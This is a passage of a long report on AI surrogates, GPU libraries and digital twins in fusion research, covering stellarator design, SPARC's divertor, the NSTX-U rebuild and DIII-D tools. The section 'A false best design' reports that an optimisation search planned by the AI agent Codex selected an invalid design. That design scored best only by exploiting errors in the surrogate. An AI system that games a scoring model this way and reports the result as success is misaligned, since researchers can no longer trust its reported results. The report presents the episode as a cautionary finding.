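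The source of the factor of 30 is less clear. EconoTimes doesn't say how many chips or cores a "CPU-based system" contains, and a server with two large processors is much faster than one with a single small processor. It also doesn't say whether the CPUs and GPUs ran equally modern software. If the CPUs ran an older code, some of the gain comes from better programming, as DISPATCH's faster CPU version suggests. Running cuPlasma on an earlier generation of GPUs would help separate the effect of the Rubin chips from that of the library, but EconoTimes reports no such test.

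The comparison also leaves out cost and electricity use. If a Rubin GPU and its share of the rack cost 30 times as much as one of the CPU systems, the simulation would finish sooner but be no cheaper. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, also chose the test and has an incentive to pick a simulation that suits them. The 30-fold speedup is therefore better read as what cuPlasma can achieve on a favourable problem than as what to expect for a typical fusion code.

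NVIDIA also gave a speed-up of as much as 60 times for two-dimensional simulations on a single GPU, and an efficiency of "up to 95%" when cuPlasma runs across several processors and systems. At 95 percent, which would be excellent, 60 GPUs would do the work of 57 perfectly coordinated ones. But EconoTimes doesn't report how many GPUs the figure refers to, or whether the problem grew along with the hardware. Efficiency is harder to maintain when the problem size is fixed, as it was when Vidyut3d had trouble beyond 40 GPUs.

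TMTPost's *英伟达推出cuPlasma计算库，加速核聚变研究及新能源开发*, a Chinese news brief, names PPPL as a co-developer of cuPlasma, alongside the companies Pacific Fusion and Inertia Enterprises and the Lawrence Livermore and Savannah River national laboratories. EconoTimes reports that NVIDIA's work with PPPL focuses on instabilities that can disrupt fusion reactions. It doesn't credit PPPL with the four-month simulation or report any speed-up for the instability work. It also doesn't mention M3D-C1 or XGC, so the factor of 30 can't be used to predict how much faster those codes will become.

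No public source reports that cuPlasma runs on STELLAR-AI, and neither EconoTimes nor TMTPost connects the two. A connection would make sense, because NVIDIA's job in STELLAR-AI is to improve the performance of codes. Both efforts also belong to the Genesis Mission, but this is weak evidence, since NVIDIA counts more than 160 projects in the mission's first phase that use its technology. No public source gives a speed-up for any fusion code on STELLAR-AI's own hardware.

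## Trained approximations and the design of stellarators

Besides running a slow code on faster chips, researchers can replace it with a surrogate, usually a neural network. To build one, they run the slow code on a large set of designs, then train the network by adjusting its internal numbers until its estimates match the code's results as closely as possible. They test the network on results they kept out of the training, because a network can fit its training examples well and still do badly on new ones. If it passes, they use it to screen far more designs, then run the slow code on the few that look best.

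How much computer time a surrogate saves depends on how many designs there are to screen. In an invented example, one simulation takes 10 hours and a designer wants to compare 100,000 shapes. Simulating them all would take a million computer-hours. With a surrogate, 2,000 training runs would take 20,000 hours. Screening all the shapes at a tenth of a second each would take less than 3 hours, and checking the best 20 with the slow code would take another 200. The total is about 20,200 hours, roughly a fiftieth of the time needed to simulate every shape. But if the designer had only 1,000 shapes to compare, simulating them all would take 10,000 hours, and using the surrogate would roughly double the computing time.

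A group has to do the training runs only once, and anyone who later uses the same surrogate gets the fast answers without repeating the 20,000 hours.

### StellFoundry and the design loop

StellFoundry, led by Michael Churchill of PPPL, builds surrogates for stellarators, the machines that confine plasma with twisted external magnets. About 30 researchers from 10 organizations work on it. The project is older than STELLAR-AI. Its formal title appears in an August 2023 entry on the website of SciDAC, the Department of Energy's programme for advanced scientific computing, *High-fidelity Digital Models for Fusion Pilot Plant Design* (2023), and in the department's *2924 FES SciDAC Awards List*. That funding round provided $112 million for 12 projects lasting up to four years, according to insideHPC's *DOE Announces $112M for Research on Computational Projects in Fusion Energy Sciences* (2023).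 The average is about $9.3 million per project, but no public source gives StellFoundry's share.

*ConStellaration* (Cadena, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) explains that stellarator designers usually work in two stages. In the first, they start with a shape for the plasma's outer surface, use a code to calculate the magnetic field inside it, and adjust the surface until the field has the properties they want. In the second, they design coils that can produce that field.

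The coils may be too difficult to build. Cadena and colleagues give the example of NCSX, a PPPL stellarator that DOE cancelled after its complicated parts raised its cost and delayed it. A power plant also needs space between the coils and the plasma for a wall, a blanket that breeds tritium, and shielding to keep neutrons from heating the superconducting magnets. But coils farther from the plasma are worse at producing fine detail in the field, so the plasma may need a smoother shape.

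A new shape changes how the plasma behaves. Turbulence may carry heat out faster, which lowers the temperature. The fast helium nuclei from fusion may also follow different paths. Each starts with 3.52 million electronvolts of energy and needs about a tenth of a second to pass most of it to the plasma. If a nucleus escapes sooner, the plasma loses that heat, and the nucleus may damage the wall. Changes in temperature and pressure also alter the magnetic field, so the designer must recalculate it.

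StellFoundry is meant to combine these calculations in one process, with quick codes for comparing many designs and detailed ones for checking a few. *StellFoundry*, a 2025 conference abstract by Churchill, Anandkumar and colleagues, lists codes for plasma stability, turbulence, fast particles, heating, neutrons and wall erosion. By then the project had made surrogates for turbulence and used them in calculations of how heat moves through the plasma. It was still developing the software and common data formats that would let the codes exchange results on large computers.

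### Predicting turbulence from the magnetic field

Turbulence is the main way heat escapes from modern, well-optimised stellarators, and simulating it takes a lot of computing time. In *How does ion temperature gradient turbulence depend on magnetic geometry?* (2025), Landreman, Choi and colleagues trained a surrogate that uses the geometry of the magnetic field and the steepness of the temperature and density profiles to estimate the heat loss. StellFoundry funded the work.

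The group assembled 23,577 stellarator plasmas. Some had simple elliptical cross-sections that rotate around the ring, some came from QUASR, a public database of optimised stellarators, and the rest had random shapes with statistics taken from 44 known designs. From these plasmas, they selected 100,705 flux tubes, which are thin bundles of neighbouring field lines. In a typical stellarator, each tube was long enough to go around the ring about twice.

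They simulated every tube twice with GX, a turbulence code written for GPUs, once with the same temperature and density gradients for every tube and once with random ones. Each of the 201,410 simulations took about 8 minutes on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, and the whole set took just under 28,000 GPU-hours.

*Overview of Stellarator Physics and Engineering Simulation and Modeling*, a 2025 conference overview by Churchill, Anandkumar and colleagues, shows a neural-network result based on a much smaller number of GX simulations, about 70,000. These are probably a subset of the same data, since about 70 percent of the 100,705 simulations with random gradients became turbulent, and Landreman and colleagues left out the rest when they fitted their heat-flux models.

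The network's main input is seven quantities at each of 96 points along the tube. They describe the strength of the field, how particles drift across it, and how closely neighbouring magnetic surfaces and field lines are packed. Two more numbers give the steepness of the temperature and density profiles. The output is one number, the average heat flux carried by the ions.

The tube's ends join up in the simulation, so the heat flux does not depend on which point counts as the start. The group therefore chose a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, where a program should recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. They also trained it on copies of the data shifted along the tube. They trained 443 versions of the network in about nine hours on 64 GPUs and kept the best 100. The surrogate's estimate is the average of those 100 networks' outputs.

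The surrogate reached an R² of 0.989 on 9,785 simulations held out of training. R² compares a model's errors with the spread of the data, so a perfect model scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The group scored its models on the logarithm of the heat flux, so the score reflects percentage errors. This suits a quantity that varied more than 10,000-fold between tubes even when the gradients were identical.

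All 100 networks together took a tenth of a second per estimate, about 4,000 times faster than GX. A single network took a thousandth of a second.

Landreman and colleagues also fitted simpler models to find out which features of the field matter most. The temperature and density gradients alone gave an R² of 0.71. Adding a single measure of geometry raised it to 0.89. That measure is the average along the tube of

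(Θ + 0.2) × |∇x|³ / B

where B is the strength of the field and |∇x| shows how tightly the magnetic surfaces are squeezed together. Θ is 1 in regions of "bad curvature", where the field bends in the direction that feeds the turbulence, and 0 elsewhere. Tightly squeezed surfaces make the temperature drop over a shorter distance, which gives the turbulence more energy, and they do the most harm in regions of bad curvature.

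Physicists had already proposed this explanation, but had tested such ideas on only a handful of stellarators at a time. The 100,000 flux tubes provide much stronger evidence for it. The measure is also useful to designers because they can calculate it directly from the magnetic field, without a neural network.

The simulations used to train the surrogate limit its accuracy. The group treated the electrons as "adiabatic", meaning they respond at once to the electric field and do not drive turbulence of their own. This made the simulations much faster but left out several kinds of instability. The GX simulations also omitted fluctuations of the magnetic field and modeled each flux tube separately from the rest of the plasma. The R² of 0.989 therefore measures how closely the surrogate reproduces these simplified simulations, not how well it matches a real stellarator.

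The held-out cases also came from the same families of shapes as the training cases, so they were a fairly easy test. Landreman and colleagues suggest adding more quasi-isodynamic stellarators, which have almost no net current flowing around the ring. Wendelstein 7-X in Germany approximates this type, and several groups want to base power plants on it.

### Using the surrogate to design

In *AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization*, Churchill, Landreman and colleagues (2026) use the surrogate in DESC, a program that adjusts the plasma's shape step by step. Co-author Noah Mandell works at Type One Energy, a partner in STELLAR-AI. Both turbulence papers credit NERSC's computers but don't mention STELLAR-AI hardware.

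An earlier group had run GX itself at every step of such an optimisation. Each step took 10 minutes and a complete run took 12 hours on one GPU, even though it considered at most two flux tubes. With the surrogate, Churchill and colleagues finished a similar optimisation in under 10 minutes, about 72 times faster. Part of the advantage is that a neural network is differentiable, so a program can calculate directly how the heat flux will respond to a small change in each input, whereas with GX it has to run more simulations.

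The factor of 72 excludes the roughly 28,600 GPU-hours it took to run the training simulations and search for the best networks. Each optimisation saves a little under 12 GPU-hours, so the surrogate would have to replace about 2,400 optimisations of this kind before it saved any computing time overall.

The surrogate predicted 25 to 50 percent less heat flux for the new shape. But when the group calculated the temperature the plasma would reach, it was hardly higher. They had minimised the heat flux at a fixed temperature gradient, whereas the temperature profile in a real stellarator steepens until it reaches a critical gradient, at which turbulence grows rapidly and prevents much further steepening. The optimiser had reduced turbulence at gradients that the plasma would never reach.

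So the group tried to raise the critical gradient itself instead. To find it, they estimated the heat flux for eight temperature gradients at each of nine depths in the plasma, or 72 estimates for every step. The optimisation still took about 10 minutes, and the critical gradient rose by 35 to 70 percent. The researchers then checked the finished design with GX.

At 8 minutes per simulation, GX would have needed 9.6 GPU-hours for each of these steps. The 28,600 GPU-hours used to build the surrogate would have been enough for about 3,000 steps with GX, or three optimisations that each ran to the limit of 1,000. On a task like this, the surrogate therefore quickly saves more computing time than it took to build, although the comparison is a little artificial because nobody would have attempted the task with GX.

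Churchill and colleagues also used the surrogate in T3D, a program that calculates how the temperature in a stellarator changes over time. The original version, with GX, took about 3 hours on 16 GPUs. With the surrogate, T3D took 4 minutes on one GPU, so it ran 45 times faster and used 720 times fewer GPU-hours. Both versions reached similar final temperatures. Their results differed at the start, when GX gave almost no heat flux and the surrogate gave far too much. The group had set a minimum heat flux in the training data, so the network was not trained on very low values.

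### A false best design

Churchill and colleagues asked OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, to plan and run a search for better optimisation settings, such as the weight given to each goal. Codex wrote a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best settings from each round and mixes and alters them to produce the next. The search completed 758 optimisations over 52 rounds in about 72 hours on four GPUs.

One design, which the group called "a cautionary tale", scored clearly higher than all the others, but its score was wrong. At two depths in the plasma, the surrogate predicted very little heat flux however steep the temperature gradient became. The 100 networks' predictions varied widely at those depths but were mostly similar elsewhere. The geometry there was unlike that of the neighbouring surfaces and probably lay outside the training data. The design also failed a basic check that its magnetic surfaces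 fit neatly inside one another.

Optimisation makes this kind of failure more likely. A test on random held-out cases measures how well a surrogate does on typical designs, but an optimiser searches for extreme ones, so it tends to select designs whose turbulence the surrogate badly underestimates. In this case the error also spread, because the score did not penalise invalid shapes and designs that wrongly scored best supplied the settings for later rounds.

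After removing the invalid designs, the group calculated how much hotter the core of each remaining plasma would become. The median improvement was about 20 percent and the largest about 44 percent, compared with about 10 percent in earlier work. The T3D comparison used the design with the 44 percent gain, so the surrogate's final temperature for that design has been checked against the slow code. But these calculations held the density and the electron temperature fixed, so the gains are promising for a design study but too uncertain to forecast a reactor's performance.

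Disagreement among the 100 networks could be a sign that a prediction is unreliable. Churchill and colleagues propose either penalising designs on which the networks disagree, or automatically running GX on them and adding the results to the training data. The second option would take more computation, but it would improve the surrogate in the regions that designers want to explore.

### HEAT-ML and the shadows on SPARC's wall

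PPPL's HEAT-ML predicts which parts of the divertor, the set of exhaust plates in Commonwealth Fusion Systems' SPARC tokamak, lie in magnetic shadow. Engineers shape the divertor's tiles so that one tile shields the vulnerable edges of the next. A code called HEAT finds the shadows by tracing the magnetic field line from each point on a tile. If the line runs into another surface, the point is in shadow and HEAT assigns it no heat.

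The journal paper on the surrogate is *Shadow masks predictions in SPARC tokamak plasma-facing components* (2025), but the most detailed figures come from slides of the same title that Corona, Churchill and colleagues presented in September 2024. The group used about 1,000 possible SPARC plasmas and one section of the divertor, with 15 tiles and more than 70,000 points spaced a millimetre apart. The network needs only four inputs: the plasma current, the safety factor near the edge (a measure of how tightly the field lines twist), and the angles of the field at the top and bottom of the section. It predicts whether each point is in shadow, and HEAT uses the resulting pattern to calculate the heat.

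The time for a complete HEAT run fell from 45 minutes to 90 seconds. The network takes only milliseconds of that. Most of the rest is spent on overhead and on reading and writing files, so a faster network would make almost no difference.

The heat calculations had an overall R² of 0.955. Of 186 cases, 178 scored above 0.75 and eight scored below, including one at 0.53. Corona, Churchill and colleagues point out in *Generalizing Shadow Mask Predictions for SPARC Plasma-Facing Components Using Machine Learning* that a mistake about shadows can lead to melted components, so those eight cases are a concern. A reliable way to recognise the bad cases without running the slow version of HEAT would be more useful to an engineer than an average score.

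HEAT-ML works only for the parts and shapes in its training data, so a new tile shape would require new data. If each of the 1,000 training cases took a full 45-minute run, generating the data took 750 hours, and HEAT-ML would have to replace a little over 1,000 runs to make up that time. It is therefore better suited to a finished wall, where operators could use it between plasma discharges or eventually during them, than to comparing many tile designs. Corona and colleagues are trying to remove the restriction to trained shapes with graph-based networks, which can represent how the points on a three-dimensional object connect.

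### From single surrogates to a whole design

The hope is that StellFoundry will provide answers in milliseconds instead of hours or days. A single turbulence network responds in about a millisecond, but the simulation it replaced took only 8 minutes. HEAT-ML takes 90 seconds in practice and replaced a 45-minute run. Surrogates would help most with calculations that take days, but training data for those calculations are the hardest to produce.

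Churchill and colleagues estimate that repeating their turbulence dataset with realistic electrons, longer simulations and a wider range of inputs could take about 200 million node-hours on the largest computers. The original dataset took less than 7,000 node-hours on a smaller machine. Frontier has about 9,400 nodes, so the larger dataset would occupy all of it for nearly two and a half years. Nobody is likely to get that much time for one surrogate, and the group is considering methods that would learn how turbulence develops over time instead of only its average result.

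Joining the codes is a separate problem. A turbulence code follows charged particles along magnetic field lines, while a neutron code follows uncharged particles through solid walls and needs detailed engineering drawings. They use different equations, grids and timescales, so one code's output may not work as another's input. This mismatch arose even in the small chain that Churchill and colleagues built. The turbulence surrogate accepts only flux tubes of a fixed length, and most of the 40 optimisations that failed did so because the software couldn't extract a suitable tube from the new shape.

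The physics is also unsettled. Simulations of single flux tubes can differ from simulations of the whole plasma, and researchers don't know how much this matters for design. Designers often use quick formulas to estimate losses of fast particles, but Churchill and colleagues note that one widely used formula correlates only weakly with the losses found in detailed simulations. A surrogate trained on an unreliable calculation would reproduce its errors.

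The University of Wisconsin–Madison, another STELLAR-AI partner, says on its *Driftless Star* project page that no existing tool can reliably predict how well a proposed stellarator will work. Experts evaluate different aspects of a design one after another with "disconnected software". Driftless Star is meant to connect these steps in one workflow, speed it up with machine learning, and run a public competition in which scientists can compare their methods. Adelle Wright works on both Driftless Star and StellFoundry, but no public source identifies Driftless Star as part of STELLAR-AI.

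Training data have become easier to find for calculations that take less computing time. ConStellaration, which the German company Proxima Fusion released in 2025, contains about 158,000 roughly quasi-isodynamic plasma shapes, a type that is scarce in Landreman's data. Very few shapes picked at random would have made a valid stellarator, so Cadena and colleagues chose properties for the magnetic field and then searched for shapes that came close to producing them. This yielded about 182,000 candidates, and their code calculated a magnetic field without errors for 158,000 of them.

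The dataset comes with three design problems of increasing difficulty. The first concerns only the plasma's shape. The second requires a field that simple coils can produce, and the third requires a stable plasma that balances compact size against simple coils. Cadena and colleagues also showed that models trained on the data can propose new shapes that meet a set of requirements, even when only a handful of the training examples meet them.

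These shapes come with no turbulence simulations. For the hardest problem, Cadena and colleagues use a simple measure of how tightly the surfaces are squeezed in regions of bad curvature, citing Landreman's results as the reason. The fields were also calculated for a plasma without pressure, whereas a reactor's plasma must have pressure.

*Generative modeling for fusion* (Padidar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has since added data on fast particles, which had been missing. The team took most of its designs from ConStellaration, QUASR and other public collections, added plasma pressure to many of them, and simulated the paths of fast helium nuclei in each one. The dataset covers more than 180,000 plasmas and took about 25,000 GPU-hours to produce, close to the total for the turbulence data. Designers normally run such simulations only on a finished design, because the simulations are too slow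 and noisy to use at every step. Models trained on the data could propose varied stellarators that hold their fast particles well, but Padidar and colleagues list designs outside the training range as a problem for future work.

The turbulence and fast-particle datasets both draw on QUASR but cover different physics. A surrogate for a whole stellarator would need both kinds of results for the same designs, along with data on coils and neutrons.

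Cianciosa (2026), of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is instead training a network directly on the equations for the balance between pressure and magnetic field, which removes the need for a training set of slow simulations. The program picks random inputs, measures how far the network's answer is from satisfying the equations, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The work is at an early stage and covers only the plasma's equilibrium, which existing codes can already calculate in minutes.

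## The link to the NSTX-U experiment

A surrogate is only as accurate as the simulation code used to train it, and physicists can check that code only against a real plasma. At PPPL, that plasma is supposed to come from NSTX-U, the laboratory's spherical tokamak. PPPL wants to connect STELLAR-AI's computers to NSTX-U so that programs can analyse measurements during an experimental session and physicists can use the results to decide what to try next. Nuclear News quotes the laboratory as saying that work on the platform includes "real-time experiment support", which could mean analysing data between plasmas or controlling a plasma while it lasts, two tasks that need very different computers.

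### Between pulses and within one

NSTX-U makes its plasma in pulses. Each will last one to about five seconds, according to a conference presentation by PPPL physicist Stefan Gerhardt, *Progress on NSTX-U Recovery* (2021). After each pulse, the team has some minutes to look at the measurements and choose settings for the next one. If too much heat landed on one part of the wall, for example, they can change the plasma's shape.

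Analysis has to fit into the pause between pulses to be useful the same day. HEAT's calculation for SPARC's wall takes 45 minutes, so its results could arrive several pulses too late, but HEAT-ML takes 90 seconds and would fit easily. The computer can also be far from the experiment, because a one-second network delay makes no difference.

Control within a pulse allows no such delay. Some instabilities grow in a few milliseconds, while a focused human operator responds "on the order of seconds", Andy Rothstein of Princeton University said in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (Hale, 2026). By then a short pulse could be over. A program has to read the sensors, calculate a response and send a command every few milliseconds, without ever being late.

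Some computers are too far away for this job. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal from Princeton to the NERSC supercomputers in Berkeley and back would need at least 40 milliseconds, before any calculation. A cluster in Princeton is close enough, but jobs on shared clusters normally wait in a queue. Probably, large computers will train the networks and a small computer beside the tokamak will run them. PPPL has not published the link's design, data rate or response time, so it is unclear whether STELLAR-AI will help control the experiment or only analyse data between pulses.

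### What a digital twin needs

One project using STELLAR-AI is a digital twin of NSTX-U. A digital twin starts with a model of one machine, including its coils, walls, heating systems and sensors, along with codes or surrogate models that simulate the plasma inside. The machine then sends the model its actual settings and measurements, and a program compares these with the model's predictions.

Suppose the model predicts a core temperature of 12 million degrees and the sensors measure 10 million. Heat may be escaping faster than the model assumes, the heating beams may be delivering less power than their settings imply, or the temperature sensor may be wrong. The program adjusts the uncertain quantities until the model agrees with as many sensors as possible. Physicists can then try the next pulse's settings on the corrected model before using them on the machine.

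Several corrections can explain the same mismatch. In *A Vision for Simulation-based, Multi-fidelity Digital Twins in Fusion Energy*, Churchill, Anandkumar and colleagues propose to handle this with AI models trained on simulations. Given readings from several sensors, such a model quickly estimates the probable values of the hidden quantities and their uncertainty. A twin that matches past pulses may still contain the wrong correction, so the better test is whether it correctly predicts a future pulse.

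Almost nothing is public about the NSTX-U twin beyond the fact that the project exists. PPPL has not published a list of the twin's models, its accuracy or a completion date. Princeton and PPPL researchers had previously worked on a tokamak twin with NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine. *AI-MACHINE LEARNING-ENABLED TOKAMAK DIGITAL TWIN* (Tang, Feibush and colleagues, 2024) describes that project, which aimed to combine engineering data with physics models accelerated by machine learning. No source connects this earlier work to STELLAR-AI.

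### Twins of running, unfinished and unbuilt machines

The closest public comparison is the digital twin of the DIII-D tokamak, which General Atomics and NVIDIA unveiled in October 2025. In *NVIDIA and General Atomics Advance Commercial Fusion Energy*, Porter describes a three-dimensional virtual machine that combines engineering drawings, sensor data, simulations and three surrogate models. One, named after the code EFIT, estimates the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic field. CAKE covers the plasma boundary, and ION ORB estimates where escaping ions deposit their heat. The team trained the surrogates on measurements and simulation results, using the DOE supercomputers Polaris and Perlmutter.

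The twin is synchronised with the real DIII-D, so researchers can use it while the tokamak runs to test what would happen if they changed a setting. About 700 scientists from 100 organisations use the facility. Porter, writing for NVIDIA, says the surrogate models produce results in seconds that took simulations hours, days or weeks, and that some are fast enough to help control the plasma. The announcement includes no error rates and no example of a virtual test that was later confirmed on the machine. It is also unclear whether the twin is finished, because the announcement first says the partners "have built" it and later that they "are building" it.

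Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a STELLAR-AI partner, is developing a digital twin at an earlier stage, before its machine, SPARC, has started up. It is working with NVIDIA and the German engineering company Siemens, according to Nuclear News' *CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital twin* (2026), and wants to use the twin to run simulations and compare them with experimental results. Until SPARC starts up, the company can compare the twin with parts but not with a plasma. It aims to start the machine by 2027, according to Latitude Media's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems launches digital twin with Nvidia and Siemens*.

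Thea Energy, a company that grew out of Princeton University and PPPL, announced on June 8 that it would develop what it called the first digital twin of a stellarator power plant (Thea Energy, 2026). The plant, Helios, has not been built. NVIDIA will provide the software platform, the engineering software company Synopsys will help simulate the blanket, and Argonne National Laboratory will calculate how neutrons behave. PPPL will supply plasma codes and verified datasets to train a surrogate model. David Gates, the company's chief technology officer, said the twin would let it "essentially run the system before we even put a shovel in the ground".

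Helios had reached only a preconceptual design by December 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Thea Energy collaborates with AI companies to develop stellarator digital twin* (2026). Thea Energy plans to run a demonstration machine, Eos, by 2030 and Helios later in that decade. StellFoundry's Michael Churchill and his colleagues call data from the physical machine "a key requirement for digital twins" because those data compensate for errors in the simulated physics. By that stricter standard, Helios cannot have a digital twin until it is built and supplying data.

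A model of Helios can still be very useful for design, and some real data could go into it. Thea Energy has tested a full-size version of its flat magnet coils at full current and full field, and Eos should eventually provide plasma measurements. But those data can only correct the model of a magnet or of Eos. Until Helios runs, nobody can tell whether its model predicts the heat losses correctly. Churchill and colleagues mostly keep to this distinction, calling StellFoundry's stellarator simulations "digital models".

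NSTX-U falls between DIII-D and Helios because it has been built and has an archive of experimental data, but has made no plasma for more than ten years.

### The failure of 2016 and the repair

NSTX-U is an upgrade of an older PPPL machine, NSTX. According to Ollwerther's *New Optimism at Lab* (2018), the upgrade cost $94 million, and PPPL intended it to double the magnetic field and the plasma current. The new machine ran for about ten weeks. PPPL's *NSTX-U FY 2016 Q4 Review* (2016) records its last plasma on June 28, 2016. One of its magnet coils then short-circuited.

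Investigators later cut the coil apart. *Forensic Analysis of Faulted NSTX-U Inner Poloidal Field Coil* reports a hole through the side wall of a cooling channel in one of the conductors. The hole was not near a brazed joint, where one might have expected a weakness.

PPPL's 2016 review suggests that the coil may have been deteriorating for some time. It shows the coil's magnetic flux per unit of current over the run, with a note about "apparent trending" followed by an exclamation mark and a question mark. A short between turns of a coil lets current bypass part of the winding, so the same current produces less field. If the trend was real, a digital twin that compared every pulse with a model of a healthy coil might have detected the problem before the coil failed. This use of a twin is more modest than predicting turbulence, and probably easier.

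The coil failure was the last in a series of faults. Gerhardt (2018) lists an electrical arc at the central heating coil in April 2015, inadequate baking of part of the divertor that September, and two problems in May 2016: cooling tubes made of the wrong material and a bent electrical connection. DOE ordered a review of the whole facility. PPPL's director, Stewart Prager, resigned in 2016. Two unnamed sources told Physics Today that DOE had forced him out, but Prager denied that anyone had asked him to resign and said he had been considering it since January.

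The review led to a Recovery Project with eight main pieces of work, including six redesigned inner coils, according to *Status and Plans for the NSTX-U Recovery Project*. By 2021 the project had finished its design and begun making and installing parts.

When PPPL launched STELLAR-AI in January 2026, it expected NSTX-U to start operating that year. The new central magnet arrived on June 3. It weighs 23,000 pounds, is about 20 feet long, and combines parts of the coils that make the main magnetic field with the coil that drives current through the plasma. Princeton University's *Delivery of magnet bundle to Princeton Plasma Physics Lab* (2026) reported that engineers would spend two months on adjustments, then slowly raise the magnet upright, connect it to the power supply, and test it. The article gave 2027 as the new expected start of experiments.

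That date fits the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative FES*, which lists "Begin NSTX-U plasma experiments" for the fiscal year from October 2026 to September 2027. The request is a plan that Congress may change. No newer start date has appeared as of early December 2026.

### How DOE rates the laboratory

The Department of Energy grades its laboratories every year. Its *Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* gave PPPL an A- in four categories: research quality and productivity, contractor leadership, business systems, and security and emergency management. PPPL received a B+ in the other four: construction and operation of research facilities; management of scientific projects; environment, safety and health; and maintenance of buildings and infrastructure.

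The categories closest to rebuilding and running a tokamak all got the lower grade, but the card doesn't include reasons, so it isn't evidence that NSTX-U was responsible. It also covers a year that ended on September 30, 2025, before STELLAR-AI launched and the magnet arrived.

DOE has nonetheless extended Princeton's contract to run PPPL for five years from April 2027. Princeton University (2026) announced the extension in August and said it expected to invest in the site's infrastructure and safety. In September the student newspaper covered the extension under the headline *PPPL contract extended amidst AI research ventures, concerns over facility management*. The headline doesn't identify the concerns, so it adds little to the grades as evidence about NSTX-U.

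### What the delay costs STELLAR-AI

Without plasma, PPPL can't test the live connection under real conditions. Its programmers can replay recordings from 2016 as if they were arriving from the machine, which would show whether the software can process the data fast enough. A replay is less useful for finding out how a new system responds when a sensor fails unexpectedly or physicists change their plan halfway through the day. It also can't show whether following the computer's recommendations improves the next pulse.

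PPPL can build the digital twin of NSTX-U now and fit it to measurements taken before the rebuild. But the rebuilt machine has a new central magnet and redesigned inner coils, so corrections to the model that worked for the 2016 machine may not work for it.

The shortage of training data may last longer. Princeton University says NSTX-U will provide data for training AI systems, but the machine has produced none since 2016. Its ten weeks of pulses, many made while the team was still learning to run it, are not much data for training a neural network. The older NSTX archive is larger but comes from a weaker machine. PPPL could also train networks on data from other tokamaks, including Britain's MAST Upgrade, and then adjust them when NSTX-U starts. Operators usually bring a new tokamak up to full current gradually, so the first pulses will probably provide little data on the most demanding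 conditions.

DOE's roadmap calls for connecting AI and large computers to NSTX-U by mid-2028 or mid-2029. If NSTX-U starts in 2027, that would leave between six months and two and a half years to make the connection. Meanwhile, PPPL and Princeton researchers have tried AI tools on DIII-D, which, unlike NSTX-U, is already producing plasma. Two of these tools address problems that a live link to NSTX-U would also face: sensors that are too slow or fail, and instabilities that grow too fast for people to react to. No public source describes either tool as part of STELLAR-AI.

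### Diag2Diag: filling in missing measurements

Diag2Diag is a neural network that uses readings from some sensors to estimate what another would have measured. It mainly estimates Thomson scattering measurements, which are made by shining a laser through the plasma and analysing the scattered light. These measurements give the temperature and density of the electrons at many points, including the hard-to-measure edge, but DIII-D takes them only about 200 times a second.

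Measurements five milliseconds apart are too infrequent to track edge-localised modes, bursts that throw heat out of the plasma's edge in a millisecond or less and could melt the wall of a reactor. Most or all of a burst can fall between two measurements. Ordinary interpolation doesn't help, because it draws a smooth line between them.

Jalalvand, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Super-Resolution*, instead used sensors that were running during the gap. Some record microwaves from the electrons, the average density along a line through the plasma, or changes in the magnetic field, at 500,000 to 2 million readings a second. Two slower instruments measure the ions and the direction of the magnetic field. The group randomly chose 4,000 DIII-D pulses from 2017 to 2022. For each Thomson measurement, they collected the latest reading from every other sensor, which gave about 135,000 examples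 for training and 41,000 for validation and testing. The network learned to predict the Thomson result from the other readings.

Once trained, the network no longer needs the laser. The group can feed it readings from any moment and get an estimate of the temperature and density, up to a million times a second, or 5,000 times as often as the real instrument. The best version had an R² of 0.92. The network may still miss fast changes, because some of its inputs arrive only 200 times a second and the group held them constant in between.

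A single score can't show whether the network gets the bursts right, because there is usually no Thomson measurement to compare with, so the group checked its estimates in two other ways. In one DIII-D pulse, more than 20 nearly identical bursts occurred, and the laser measured each at a different stage. The group combined these measurements into a picture of a whole burst. The network's estimate for one burst, which fell between laser measurements at 3,791 and 3,800 milliseconds, closely followed the combined picture. The group also compared the network's estimates with measurements from a special mode in which DIII-D fires its lasers in rapid succession for a short time, and the two agreed well.

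These are good tests, but they cover few pulses and come from the machine that supplied the training data. The network could learn what bursts look like only from laser measurements that happened to coincide with them, so it may do worse on unusual bursts than on the regular ones in the test.

Jalalvand and colleagues then used the estimates to study how to prevent the bursts. Coils outside the plasma can add small ripples to the magnetic field, and the leading theory is that these create magnetic islands at the top and bottom of the steep edge region. Heat and particles leak across the islands, which flattens the temperature and density there and keeps the pressure from building up. Real measurements had been too coarse to show this flattening in both quantities at both places. The synthetic data showed it, at times and positions that broadly matched simulations. But the density at the outer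 end of the edge region changed differently than in the simulation. The group suggests that the coarse spacing of the Thomson measurements or the simulation's fixed boundary may explain the difference.

The Department of Energy's *Filling in the Gaps* (2026) says the synthetic data "confirmed" how the islands suppress the bursts, but also calls the study "proof-of-concept evidence". The second description is safer because a neural network's estimate isn't a new measurement of the islands, though it can support a theory, particularly when the network has passed independent checks.

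Diag2Diag could also replace measurements lost when a sensor breaks. In the Andlinger Center's *New AI enhances the view inside fusion energy systems* (2025), Egemen Kolemen, who led the research, described it as a boost for diagnostics "without spending hardware money". His colleague SangKyeun Kim expects commercial machines to have far fewer sensors than today's experiments. The network needs real Thomson measurements to learn from, so a plant that never had a Thomson system would have to use a network trained on another machine, which the DIII-D study doesn't test. For the same reason, PPPL would probably need data from NSTX-U's own plasmas before it could trust Diag2Diag there.

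### PACMAN: control in milliseconds

PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning) is a software framework for running AI models inside a tokamak's control system. Researchers had usually built each AI controller from scratch. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues wanted a common structure to which they could add new controllers (*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, 2025).

Each cycle passes through four blocks. The first collects the latest measurements and checks them for errors, such as a temperature below zero or a reading that is too old. In the second, models estimate what the plasma is doing or will do next. Controllers in the third block use those estimates to make requests, such as for more heating. The fourth applies fixed limits and passes the requests to lower-level programs, which work out the exact commands for the hardware. Models can't exchange information with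 each other, and neither can controllers, so none has to wait for another of its kind and the team could later run them in parallel.

The group describes five experiments on DIII-D:

| Task | What the system adjusted | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|
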